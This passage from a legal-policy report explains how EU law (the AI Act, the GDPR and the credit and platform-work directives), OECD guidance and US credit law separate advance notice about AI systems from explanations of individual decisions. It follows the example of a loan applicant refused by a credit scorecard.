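Only the rights to request information could give Ana the reasons for her refusal, and only if she is allowed to request reasons. The other three are transparency in the working sense. We therefore can't tell from the 25% figure how many of these requirements involve explaining anything.

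The comparison also dates from 2024 and mixes laws with drafts and voluntary frameworks. Its American documents include President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025.

### The OECD's 2026 guidance for companies

The OECD has since tried to make its principles more practical. Its *AI Risk & Accountability* page describes the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework, which lets developers of advanced AI submit reports on how they reduce risks. These reports provide transparency about companies and their systems, but would not help someone in Ana's position understand a decision.

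The *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* is more relevant to her. The OECD (2026) published this voluntary guidance in February for multinational companies that supply, develop or use AI. It defines transparency, explainability and traceability separately, and repeats much of the earlier rationale, including the drawbacks of explanation and the list of what an explanation might contain.

Explainability now serves "stakeholders" generally, not only the people an outcome affects, and the OECD adds that developers need it to learn from a system's failures. The exception for source code now applies "unless required by law". For traceability, companies could document their complete code where relevant and feasible, so the lender might have to keep code for an auditor that it need not show Ana.

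The practical examples that follow draw the distinction less clearly. In one, the OECD recommends clear explanations of automated decisions, especially those that significantly affect individuals, and lists their contents as the logic, main parameters and potential outcomes of the process. But the lender could describe all of these before Ana applied, so such an explanation might never mention her missed payment.

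The OECD lists four things to include in a model's explanations, where relevant: the type and source of the input data, how the system transforms the data, the criteria and rationale for the decision, and a disclosure that AI was used. After the lender refuses her application, Ana wants the rationale. The disclosure is notice, and if the lender gives it only in the refusal letter, she learns about the model too late to take her application elsewhere.

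## What does the EU AI Act require to be disclosed before and during use?

Recital 27 of the EU AI Act adopts the expert group's broad sense of transparency, which includes explainability. But the recital calls the group's seven principles non-binding, and recitals help courts interpret a law without creating duties of their own. Companies' duties are in the articles, which contain much less about explanation.

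The main duties to disclose information before and during use are in Articles 11, 13, 26, 50 and 53. None of these contains the word "explainability". The closest phrase is in Article 13, which mentions information "relevant to explain" a system's output. Article 86 gives some people a right to an explanation, but it concerns decisions already made. "Transparency" is in the headings of Article 13, the chapter on chatbots and AI-generated content, and an annex on general-purpose models, and it refers to a different duty in each.

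Ana's lender uses an AI system in the high-risk category, which carries the heaviest duties. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of this category.

### The file for the authorities

Article 11 requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before putting the system on the market, and to keep that documentation up to date. It is meant for national authorities and notified bodies (organisations that check products against EU rules).

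Annex IV lists what the technical documentation must contain. For Ana's scorecard, this would include its general logic (adding and subtracting points), the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the scorecard is meant to optimise, and the relevance of its parameters. The provider also has to describe where the training data came from and how it was labelled, report the scorecard's accuracy for particular groups of people, and include signed and dated test reports.

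The provider already has some of this information on file but may have to run new tests to supply the rest, for example to check whether the model might discriminate.

With a model as simple as the scorecard, the file would contain nearly everything needed to work out why the lender refused Ana. But the authority would not have her figures, which are in the lender's logs. Deployers must normally keep these logs for at least six months. Ana has no right under Article 11 to see the file.

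It is also unclear how often anyone will read the documentation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus" with which the European Parliament and Council amended the Act in July, mentions that notified bodies currently deal with only one of the uses listed in Annex III, biometric systems, and not with others such as credit scoring and hiring. A credit model's documentation might therefore stay with the provider until a national authority asks for it. The amended Act also lets bodies that enforce equality law get the documentation through the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products, if they need it for their work.

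### Instructions for the deployer

*Article 13* covers what the provider must tell the deployer. A high-risk system must come with instructions for use that state its purpose, its tested accuracy and what might reduce it, any known risks, the human oversight it needs and, where relevant, how to read its logs. These instructions count as transparency under the working definition because the provider can write them once, before any lender has scored an applicant, and give every lender the same text.

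The article's first paragraph is harder to classify. It requires providers to design the system so that deployers can "interpret a system's output and use it appropriately". If the loan officer sees that Ana scored 32, this could mean that the system must let the officer find out only what a 32 means, or also why Ana got it.

#### The case for disclosure

To know what a score of 32 means, the officer needs the pass mark of 40 and perhaps the share of applicants with similar scores who repaid their loans. These facts are the same for everyone, and the provider can print them in the instructions.

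Several parts of the text support this reading. The article's heading pairs transparency with "provision of information to deployers". The instructions must describe the system's capability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable", which suggests that some lawful systems won't have this capability. The article also ties the appropriate degree of transparency to the duties of providers and deployers in one section of the Act, which does not include Article 86. A provider could argue that it never had to design its model with Ana's right to an explanation in mind.

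#### The case for explanation

The duty to design an interpretable system is not qualified by "where applicable". The provider must also describe in the instructions the technical measures that help deployers interpret outputs, and must assess under Annex IV which measures are needed. These requirements suggest that a printed manual is not always enough. Recital 72 cites the opacity and complexity of some AI systems as the reason for the rule, and adds that deployers should be able to understand how a system works.

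Some engineers already read Article 13 this way. The aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide to complying with it, recommends explainability techniques for the design duty and for several items in the instructions for use.

The deployer's duties also support this reading. As deployer, the lender must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. Say a clerk recorded Ana's debts as 40% of her income when they were really 30%. An officer who sees only a score of 32 and a pass mark of 40 will probably sign the refusal. If she can also see that the debts lowered the score by 40 points, she might check them against Ana's bank statement, correct the figure, and find that Ana has 42 points and should get the loan.

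The explanation reading fits the design duty better, though most of the instructions fit the disclosure reading. Even under the explanation reading, the provider only has to enable the lender to account for an output. This provides explainability in the working sense but not an explanation, because Article 13 doesn't require anyone to write down the reasons Ana was refused or send them to her.

The Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on this article. Those guidelines may favour one reading, but only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the article authoritatively.

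### Notice to workers and applicants

Under *Article 26*, a deployer that uses an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about people must inform them that they are subject to its use. The lender must therefore tell Ana that it uses such a system, but the article itself doesn't require further details, such as which data the model takes in or how often it is wrong. The lender already knows that it uses the model, so it can comply by adding a line to its application form.

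The article doesn't set a deadline for the lender to tell applicants, whereas employers must inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace. The lender might therefore try to put the line in its refusal letter. The wording that people "are subject to" the system suggests, though not conclusively, that they should know while it is still being used on them.

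Deployers must also report risks they find while using a system. If the lender has reason to think that the model presents a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority, and stop using the model. Where data protection law requires an impact assessment, the lender must use the information in the provider's instructions to carry it out.

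### Chatbots and AI-generated content

Article 50 applies to certain systems whether or not they are high-risk. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, divide it into four duties:

- Providers of chatbots and other interactive systems must design them so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.
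- Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a form that software can detect.
- Deployers of systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data must tell the people exposed to them.
- Deployers must disclose that a deepfake, or a text informing the public on a matter of public interest, comes from AI.

The disclosure requirements have exceptions, mainly for law enforcement. People must get the information clearly, and no later than when they first interact with the system or are first exposed to its output. According to the Commission, a sentence in the terms of use isn't clear enough, because people often don't read them.

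In all four cases the company already knows the fact it has to disclose. Marking is still difficult because the provider has to find an effective and robust technical method. The mark is also hidden from human viewers. According to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a company that publishes a deepfake can't rely on the provider's mark and must add a label that people can see or hear.

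The four duties require minimal information. A shop that uses emotion recognition on its customers has to tell them that the system is operating, but not what it is for. None of the duties requires disclosing the reasons for an output.

The guidelines are more demanding about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks such as booking a hotel or negotiating a contract. An agent should disclose that it is artificial and on whose behalf it is acting. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will contact people, it should design the agent to identify itself wherever contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines are not binding. Disclosing whom the agent acts for also arguably goes beyond Article 50, which is about people knowing that they are dealing with AI.

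The chatbot duty doesn't apply to the model that scored Ana, because the Commission excludes decision-support systems that run in the background. The Act doesn't yet give her a right to know that AI assessed her application, though if the lender's website has a chatbot that helps applicants fill in the form, she has had a right since August to know that the chatbot is AI.

### Documentation of general-purpose models

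A general-purpose AI model can do many tasks, and other companies build their own systems on it. The lender's chatbot, for example, probably runs on a large language model from another firm. Under *Article 53*, that firm must give different information to three audiences.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can request technical documentation on how the firm trained and tested the model and how it performed. National authorities that need this documentation request it through the AI Office, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. Companies that intend to build on the model get enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act, subject to protection for trade secrets. The heading of *Annex XII* calls this "transparency information", although it goes to other AI companies. The public gets a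 summary of the content used for training.

Some of this is ordinary record-keeping, but the firm has to write the public summary specially, using the AI Office's template. Firms that release a model under a free and open-source licence, with its parameters and certain other information public, must still publish the summary, but they don't have to prepare the first two sets of documents unless the model poses systemic risks.

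The information gets less detailed as it passes from the chatbot's developer to the lender to Ana. The developer may learn a great deal about the model's limits, the lender will learn whatever the developer passes on, and Ana learns only that she is talking to AI.

### What applies in December 2026

| Duty | Who tells whom | What | When | Does the information already exist? | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
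| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Provider to authorities and notified bodies | Design, data, tests and risks | Ready before the system is on the market | Partly; the provider may have to run tests | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Provider to deployer | Purpose, accuracy, limits, how to interpret outputs | With the system | Mostly, once the provider has tested the system | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
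| Notice at work (Article 26) | Employer to workers and their representatives | That they will be subject to the system | Before use | Yes | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Notice about decisions (Article 26) | Deployer to affected people | That they are subject to the system | Not stated | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
| Chatbot notice (Article 50) | Provider to users, through the system | That they are dealing with AI | By the first interaction | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
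| Marking of content (Article 50) | Provider to anyone with detection software | That AI made or altered the content | In each output | Yes, but the mark takes engineering | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for older systems |
| Biometric notices and content labels (Article 50) | Deployer to people exposed | That the system is operating, or that content is from AI | By the first exposure | Yes | 2 August 2026 |
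| Model documentation (Article 53) | Model provider to the AI Office and to system developers | Training, tests, capabilities and limits | On request for the AI Office; continuously for developers | Partly | 2 August 2025 |
| Training summary (Article 53) | Model provider to the public | Content used for training | Not stated | No, someone has to write it | 2 August 2025 |

The Article 50 duties have applied since 2 August 2026. Providers that already had a generative system on the market by then had until 2 December to start marking its output. Companies do not have to mark content they generated before 2 August, but they must label a text on a matter of public interest if they publish it after that date. A company that breaches Article 50 risks a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized firms.

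The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Parliament and Council postponed them because technical standards were late and some countries had been slow to set up their authorities. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including Ana's loan, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Ana could wait much longer than that. The Parliament and Council kept an exemption for high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, which lasts until their design changes significantly. If a private lender introduces its scorecard before December 2027 and leaves the design alone, it won't have to notify applicants under Article 26. The provider can even sell the same model to other lenders afterwards without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if their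 design doesn't change. The loophole is significant for credit scoring because a lender may be happy to use the same model for years, although one that wants to update its model will eventually lose the exemption.

### Transparency as a means or an end

These duties have different recipients because they serve different purposes. Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023) argue in *Bridging the Transparency Gap* that the Act treats transparency as a means to other goals, such as accountability and human rights. By contrast, in explainable AI, the research field that develops methods for explaining models' outputs, transparency is an end in itself, a property that an algorithm has or lacks regardless of who uses it. They call this difference the "transparency gap".

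In the research field's view, Ana's scorecard is transparent because anyone who reads it can follow it. Legally, it also matters who has the scorecard and what they can do with it. If the provider locks the only copy in a drawer, the scorecard is just as easy to follow but much less useful.

Gyevnar and colleagues think this gap explains why many computer scientists criticise the Act's requirements as ineffective or technically infeasible. These critics read the requirements as engineering instructions, when they should ask which design choices help or hinder the law's aims. The law routinely adapts scientific concepts to its own purposes. For instance, not everything a scientist would call a cause is a cause in law. The paper therefore doesn't attribute the mismatch mainly to lawmakers' ignorance.

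They also distinguish a trustworthy system, which gives its user good reasons to accept an output, from an accountable one, which lets people assign blame when the output is wrong. A loan officer deciding whether to rely on Ana's score needs the error rate and the breakdown of points. If the score turns out to be wrong, a court would want to know who chose the pass mark, who typed in her debts, and who signed the refusal.

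The paper is about the proposed Act, but the final version supports the paper's argument. Article 13 requires the degree of transparency that providers and deployers need to comply with their duties. Under the labelling rule for text, a company doesn't have to disclose that AI wrote a text if a competent person has reviewed its substance and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. This exception would make little sense if transparency were an end in itself. In the Commission's examples, a sustainability report checked by compliance staff needs no label, but an article that an editor has only corrected for grammar does.

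The contrast probably describes the research too starkly. Gyevnar and colleagues themselves note that explainable AI now focuses largely on explanations designed for people, and they cite work that groups users by what they need to know.

Treating transparency as a means also makes it harder to tell how much transparency is enough. An engineer can test whether a model's score breaks down into points per feature, but whether the model is transparent enough for "appropriate" use depends on what the deployer is supposed to do with it. This is largely why Article 13 has two plausible readings. Gyevnar and colleagues asked lawmakers to define transparency. Recital 27 now describes it, but the Act's binding definitions, in Article 3, do not include it.

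The Act gives public authorities access to the most detailed information about a high-risk system and gives the people it affects the least. This division is reasonable because an authority could look for discrimination across thousands of refused applications. But it will help applicants only if the authorities have the staff and expertise to read the files, and delays in setting up those authorities were one reason the high-risk duties were postponed.

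## What does EU law require to be explained after a decision?

Suppose Ana's refusal letter gives no reasons. The GDPR, the AI Act and the Consumer Credit Directive could each entitle her to an explanation. If she delivered meals for an app, the Platform Work Directive would give her a similar right for decisions about her work. These rights overlap but have different conditions, so she may qualify for one and not another.

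### One phrase in three articles

Under the GDPR, a controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. A controller that makes automated decisions about people must tell them so, give them "meaningful information about the logic involved", and describe the significance and expected consequences of those decisions for them.

This duty appears in three articles that apply at different times. Article 13 applies when the controller collects data from the person, so Ana's lender must give her the information when she fills in the form. Article 14 covers data from other sources, such as another bank. Article 15 lets her ask for the information herself, including after the refusal.

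Articles 13 and 15 of the GDPR use the same wording, but Article 13 applies when Ana fills in the form, before there is any refusal to explain. There, the wording seems to require only a general description of the model. If it means the same in Article 15, a general description is also all she can demand after the decision. But if Article 15 covers the reasons Ana was refused, Article 13 seems to require reasons for a decision that nobody has made yet. Much of the 2017 dispute over whether the GDPR contains a right to explanation was about this problem.

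Two judgments on credit scoring have since resolved most of it. The first settled who can be required to provide the information, and the second settled what that information must contain.

### When a score is itself the decision

SCHUFA is a German company that compares people with others who have similar characteristics to predict whether they will repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to disclose her data and erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

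That last point was a serious defence. The controller must provide information about the logic "at least" for decisions covered by Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. If only the bank made a decision, SCHUFA did not have to tell OQ anything about its logic. The bank might have to, but a bank that buys a score generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it, so OQ could have been left without an explanation from either company.

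In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. A credit agency like SCHUFA, which produced the score in this case, must therefore provide information about the logic behind it. The agency also needs a legal basis for the scoring, because Article 22 of the GDPR prohibits such decisions unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

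Ana's lender runs its own model, and a loan officer signs the refusal. If the officer approves whatever the model recommends, the judgment probably still applies, because the Court relied on the broad meaning of "decision" and on how far the score determined the result, and both points hold for a score produced in-house. The lender could argue that the Court was worried about people losing a right when one company produces the score and another makes the decision, whereas here one company does both, but that was only one of the Court's reasons.

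The argument is much stronger if the officer really reviews the file. The decision is then probably not based solely on automated processing, so Ana loses her GDPR right to an explanation, even though a careful review benefits her in most other ways.

### A refusal over ten euros a month

The second case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer known as CK a contract costing 10 euros a month. The company relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough for her to understand her score.

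Dun & Bradstreet then gave CK no further information, and the city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had already complied. CK went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who listed the minimum she should receive: the data used about her, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted her to receive a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information.

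There was good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received showed that her credit standing was very good, while the profile behind the refusal rated her as unable to afford 10 euros a month.

#### What the explanation must contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised "a genuine right to an explanation" under Article 15 of the GDPR, covering both how the automated mechanism works and its result. This contradicts scholars who argued in 2017 that the GDPR contains no such right. The GDPR mentions an explanation of the decision only in a recital, and Article 22 lists only the rights to human intervention, to express a view and to contest the decision. The Court reasoned that people can't make full use of those rights without understanding the reasons for the decision, so the information provided under Article 15 has to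 include those reasons.

The Court interpreted the right partly by comparing translations. "Meaningful" is closer to "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions and to "important" in the Spanish and Polish ones, and the Court decided that these meanings complement each other. For "logic", the Czech version uses a word for procedure and the Polish version uses a word for principles. The controller must therefore explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" in using the person's data to obtain a specific result.

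The Court then held that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. This means much of the expert's list doesn't count as an explanation. A controller also can't plead that its model is too complicated, because the GDPR, as the Court reads it, has no exception like the OECD's "where feasible". Presumably a lender whose neural network can't be explained should not let it decide alone, although the Court didn't say so.

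The Court also made a suggestion. For a credit profile, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is a counterfactual explanation, and for Ana it could be one line in a letter:

> You scored 32 points and needed 40. Your debts took off 40 points and your missed payment took off 10. Without the missed payment, you would have got the loan.

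Sending her the scorecard with her figures filled in would probably also do, since the Court objected only to *complex* formulas.

Even with a model this simple, the lender has to choose what to hold fixed. Ana would have needed an income of 40,000 euros if her debts had stayed at 40% of her income. But if her debts had stayed at 12,800 euros, their actual amount, an income of 36,000 would have been enough, because the percentage would have fallen as her income rose. Both statements are correct, and the judgment doesn't specify which one the lender should give, although the second describes her situation much better.

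One paragraph of the judgment's English version could support a less detailed explanation, because it requires only that the person be able to understand *which* of their data the controller used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used". The release isn't binding, but it fits the rest of the judgment better. A list of Ana's three figures would hardly explain how the lender applied its procedure to them.

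#### How this answers the puzzle

The words "actually applied" matter most, because the lender can tell Ana which procedure it used, and with what result, only after the decision. Before she applies, it can describe only the procedure it intends to use. The phrase "the logic involved" can therefore have one meaning in all three articles, an account of how data lead to a result, and still require more under Article 15, because by then there is a result.

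CK's case shows why people need an explanation after the decision. A general description of equal weighting could have been a good notice beforehand, but it was no use for finding out why a customer with apparently excellent credit had failed the assessment. The Court held that if the two results differed, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how the actual profiling produced the failing one.

This solution is partly an inference. The Court repeated that the right of access "forms a whole" with the duties in Articles 13 and 14, but it was interpreting Article 15 and didn't specify what a controller must say in advance. A sensible minimum would be for Ana's lender to tell applicants that income raises the score and that debts and missed payments lower it. On this reading, the same phrase requires transparency before the decision and an explanation after it, as this report uses those terms.

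#### Who checks the explanation

A controller could send Ana a clear and concise explanation that is false. The Vienna court asked whether she must be able to verify such an explanation, and the Court of Justice gave her less than the expert had recommended. A list of other people's scores contains their personal data, and a formula may be a trade secret. If a controller believes the information is protected, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see.

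Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret. The Court held that a member state can't decide the outcome in advance this way. SCHUFA merely cited secrecy in OQ's case, which would presumably fail for the same reason.

So someone independent can examine the formula, but Ana may not get to see it herself, and she would have to start a dispute first. Few people would go through a dispute as long as CK's over a phone contract. It took more than five years to get from the 2019 ruling to the judgment in Luxembourg, and the case then went back to Vienna for the final decision.

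Checking the data is easier. Everyone has a right to a copy of their personal data, whether or not the decision was automated. If a clerk had typed in Ana's debts wrongly, she could find the mistake and have it corrected without knowing anything about the model.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from a deployer that makes a decision about them on the basis of a high-risk system's output, even if the decision isn't fully automated. The system must be listed in Annex III, and systems used in critical infrastructure are excluded. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Stanciu (2025), in *Zwischen Innovation und Verantwortung*, a presentation for German lawyers, calls this the only right that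 the Act gives to affected persons.

The deployer must explain the AI system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The explanation covers the loan officer's part as well as the model's. Ana could learn whether the officer was free to overrule the score, and whether the lender has a policy on missed payments that isn't part of the model.

On the other hand, Article 86 doesn't mention logic. A lender might tell Ana that the model advised refusal, that the officer agreed, and that the main element of the decision was a low score. She would then know the role of the AI system, but not why her score was low. This is hardly a meaningful explanation, and a court might well reject it, but the GDPR rules it out more clearly.

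Article 86 is also missing from the list of duties that carry the same fines as Article 50. Penalties are mostly left to national law. The European Parliament and Council have given the AI Office power to fine companies for breaching any applicable provision, including unlisted ones, but only for systems the Office supervises. These are mainly systems built on a company's own general-purpose model or embedded in very large online platforms, which would exclude an ordinary credit scorecard.

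### Credit law takes precedence

Under Article 86(3), the right applies "only to the extent" that EU law doesn't already provide it elsewhere. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which has applied since 20 November 2026, is now another source of the right for consumer loans. Under its Article 18(8), a consumer can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of a creditworthiness assessment if the lender used automated processing of personal data. The explanation must include the logic and risks of the processing, and its significance and effects on the decision.

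Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, concludes that Article 86 does not apply to credit scoring and that the Directive is the central provision. This is very likely right for an ordinary borrower like Ana. The Directive covers the logic of the automated processing, which Article 86 doesn't mention, and its phrase "effects on the decision" is close to the AI system's role in the decision, which Article 86 does cover. The Directive also applies when automated processing is only part of the assessment, so the lender can't avoid it by having an officer sign the letter.

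That conclusion does not hold for all credit scoring, however, because the Directive protects consumers and excludes mortgages and most loans above 100,000 euros. If Ana were a self-employed baker borrowing for a new oven, she would not be a consumer, but the lender would still be assessing a natural person's creditworthiness, which Annex III covers. Article 86 could then give her a right to an explanation. It might also add a little in Ana's own case. The Directive requires an explanation of the *assessment*, and if the lender refused her for an unrelated reason, such as having stopped lending in her region, that reason would be part of the decision but not of the assessment.

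The Directive makes the explanation more useful than Article 86 does, because the consumer's right to human intervention also includes expressing a view and asking the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses an application must tell the consumer how to contest the decision and, if it used automated processing, must disclose that too. Ana would at least learn from the refusal letter that a model was involved, even if nobody had told her before.

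The loan applicant can also check the explanation against the rules on what information lenders may use. Górski notes that lenders must base the credit assessment on relevant and accurate information about income, expenses and other financial and economic circumstances. If the explanation showed that the model had rated her lower because of her friends on a social network, she could object that the lender should not have used this information.

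The GDPR still applies. If the model made the decision alone, Ana could ask for an explanation under both laws, and it would be sensible for the lender to answer both requests in one letter.

### Advance information and explanations for platform workers

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 separates the two duties more clearly than the other three laws do. It covers people who find work through digital platforms, such as couriers and drivers, whether or not they are employees.

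Article 9 requires the platform to tell workers in advance, in writing and no later than their first working day, that it uses automated systems to monitor them or make decisions about them. It must state what kinds of decisions these systems make or support, and the main parameters and their relative importance, including how a worker's data or behaviour affects the result. It must also give the grounds on which it may suspend an account or refuse payment.

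Article 11 entitles a worker to an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and to a contact person with whom to discuss the facts and reasons. When the platform suspends or closes an account, refuses to pay for work, or makes a decision of similar weight, it must give its reasons in writing without being asked. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks.

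A courier might learn from the Article 9 document that late deliveries count heavily and can lead to suspension. That document is general and does not depend on her own record. Under Article 11, she would learn that the platform suspended her because of four late deliveries last Friday. She could then reply that the restaurant had been late with all four orders.

Article 9 requires the platform to describe a system, while Article 11 requires it to give the reasons for one decision. This difference is also the most reliable way to tell disclosure from explanation. Timing doesn't quite separate the two articles. The platform must provide the written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect, so it can send them while the courier's account is still open, and the Article 9 document is also available later on request.

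Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Directive into national law. A directive generally can't impose duties directly on a private company, so a courier in a country that has missed the deadline can't simply sue the platform under Article 11. She may be able to claim damages from the state instead. The same applies to Ana and the Consumer Credit Directive. The GDPR and the AI Act are regulations, so they bind companies directly.

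### The four rights compared

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 | Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Platform Work Directive, Article 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A request about an automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | A decision with such effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights | A consumer's request after a creditworthiness assessment | Any automated or supported decision about a platform worker; serious ones require written reasons without a request |
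| Duty-holder | Controller, which can be a credit agency | Deployer | Lender | Platform |
| Content | Procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data, and the result | Role of the AI system and main elements of the decision | The assessment, with the logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing | The decision, with the facts and reasons |
| Degree of automation | Solely automated, including a score on which others draw strongly | Decision based on a high-risk system's output; a person may decide | Automated processing is part of the assessment | Automated system makes or supports the decision |
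| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 2 August 2026 on paper | 20 November 2026, through national law | 2 December 2026, through national law |

The laws differ most in practice in how automated a decision must be. Under the GDPR, Ana has to show that the decision was fully or almost fully automated, and for that she would need to know how the officer works. Under the other three laws, it is enough that an automated system contributed. All three were adopted after 2018, and by then lawmakers had probably noticed how easily a company can add a human signature to an automated decision.

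Only the GDPR can place the duty to explain on an outside credit agency that does the scoring. The other three place it on the organisation that deals with the person, which is convenient for Ana but leaves the lender dependent on its supplier for the reasons. The AI Act's design duty in Article 13 should help with this once it applies.

### Does the postponement reach Article 86?

The Parliament and Council postponed the main duties for high-risk systems in July 2026, but it is unclear whether they also postponed the right to an explanation.

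The delay to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems doesn't formally apply to Article 86, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. Under *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 apart from listed exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems covers Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and isn't among the exceptions. The reasons for the delay, missing technical standards and national authorities, don't apply to it either, since a lender needs neither to tell an applicant why it refused her a loan.

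But Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in Section 1. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists the classification rules among those that start only in December 2027. A lender can argue that until then no credit model is legally high-risk, so Article 86 does not cover any. Ana could reply that the article refers directly to systems "listed in Annex III", and that her lender's model is plainly on the list.

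Even if she won that argument, she would face the exemption for systems that are already on the market when the high-risk rules begin in December 2027 and whose design stays the same. The exemption applies to "operators", a term that includes deployers, and vbw's *Handlungshilfe zum Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a guide from a Bavarian business association, also applies it to both providers and deployers. Any model that a lender uses today is already on the market. Read literally, the exemption therefore removes nearly every decision that Article 86 could cover at present.

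A court might conclude that lawmakers never meant the exemption to take away an affected person's right against a deployer. The recital on the exemption describes it as giving *providers* enough time, and the consequences it mentions, such as new certification, are matters for providers. This argument is not strong, because the article itself does not distinguish between providers and deployers, and an article prevails over a recital when the two conflict.

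Ana should assume that Article 86 won't help her before December 2027, and perhaps not for years after that if her lender doesn't change its model. She can rely on credit law instead. A job applicant is much worse off, because Article 86 would have been her main right to an explanation. If a recruiter rejects her after reading an AI system's ranking, the decision may not be automated enough for the GDPR, and neither of the two directives covers ordinary hiring.

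### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions. They belong to the same package as the AI Act amendments, but lawmakers haven't adopted this part. The German security firm usd, in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, expects agreement on the rest of the package in the first half of 2027.

Article 22 currently gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to solely automated decisions, and the Court of Justice reads it as a prohibition. The Commission proposes to rewrite it as a list of cases in which such decisions are allowed. Under the proposal, an automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Ana's lender could then face less legal risk if it made loan decisions without a loan officer.

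The proposal would keep the phrase about meaningful information. If more lenders relied on models alone to make decisions, more refusals would fall under Article 15, and more applicants could demand the explanation that CK sought. But they would lose the human review that might have prevented some of those refusals.

Another proposed change could make the right harder to use by letting a controller refuse an access request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. A request for reasons in order to contest an automated refusal should not count as abuse, because the Court has called contesting such decisions the main purpose of the information. It is less clear whether Ana could request the reasons to prepare a discrimination claim, and a lender that expected to be sued would have an incentive to call her request an abuse.

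## How do laws outside the EU divide notice from explanation?

The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, according to *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), so if Ana applied for her loan in Denver, her rights would come from two separate laws. A federal credit law that predates modern AI would entitle her to reasons for the refusal, and a Colorado law that takes effect in January 2027 would entitle her to notice of the model. California, the UK, South Korea and Canada each combine the two duties differently, and their laws rarely use the word "explainability".

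### Reasons without notice in American credit law

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that she has 60 days to ask for them.

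The lender has the same duty to explain its decision whether a neural network or a loan officer made it. It doesn't have to tell the applicant beforehand that it uses a model, or mention the model in its decision letter.

The lender must give the applicant its principal reasons, and can't just write that she failed to reach its pass mark. The reasons must be factors that it actually scored, even if their connection with repaying a loan would puzzle her (the commentary's example is "age of automobile"). But the lender need not say how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence", so the letter can be much less informative than the counterfactual explanation that the EU's Court of Justice suggested.

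#### Two lawful ways to choose the reasons

If the lender uses a scoring system, it also has to work out which factors were the principal ones. The commentary allows it to compare Ana's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors on which she falls furthest below the average are the reasons. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

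Suppose the averages on the 50-point scorecard are as follows:

| | Ana | Applicants who just passed | Ana's gap | All applicants | Ana's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +32 | +30 | +2 | +38 | −6 |
| Missed payments | −10 | −4 | −6 | −5 | −5 |
| Debts | −40 | −36 | −4 | −28 | −12 |
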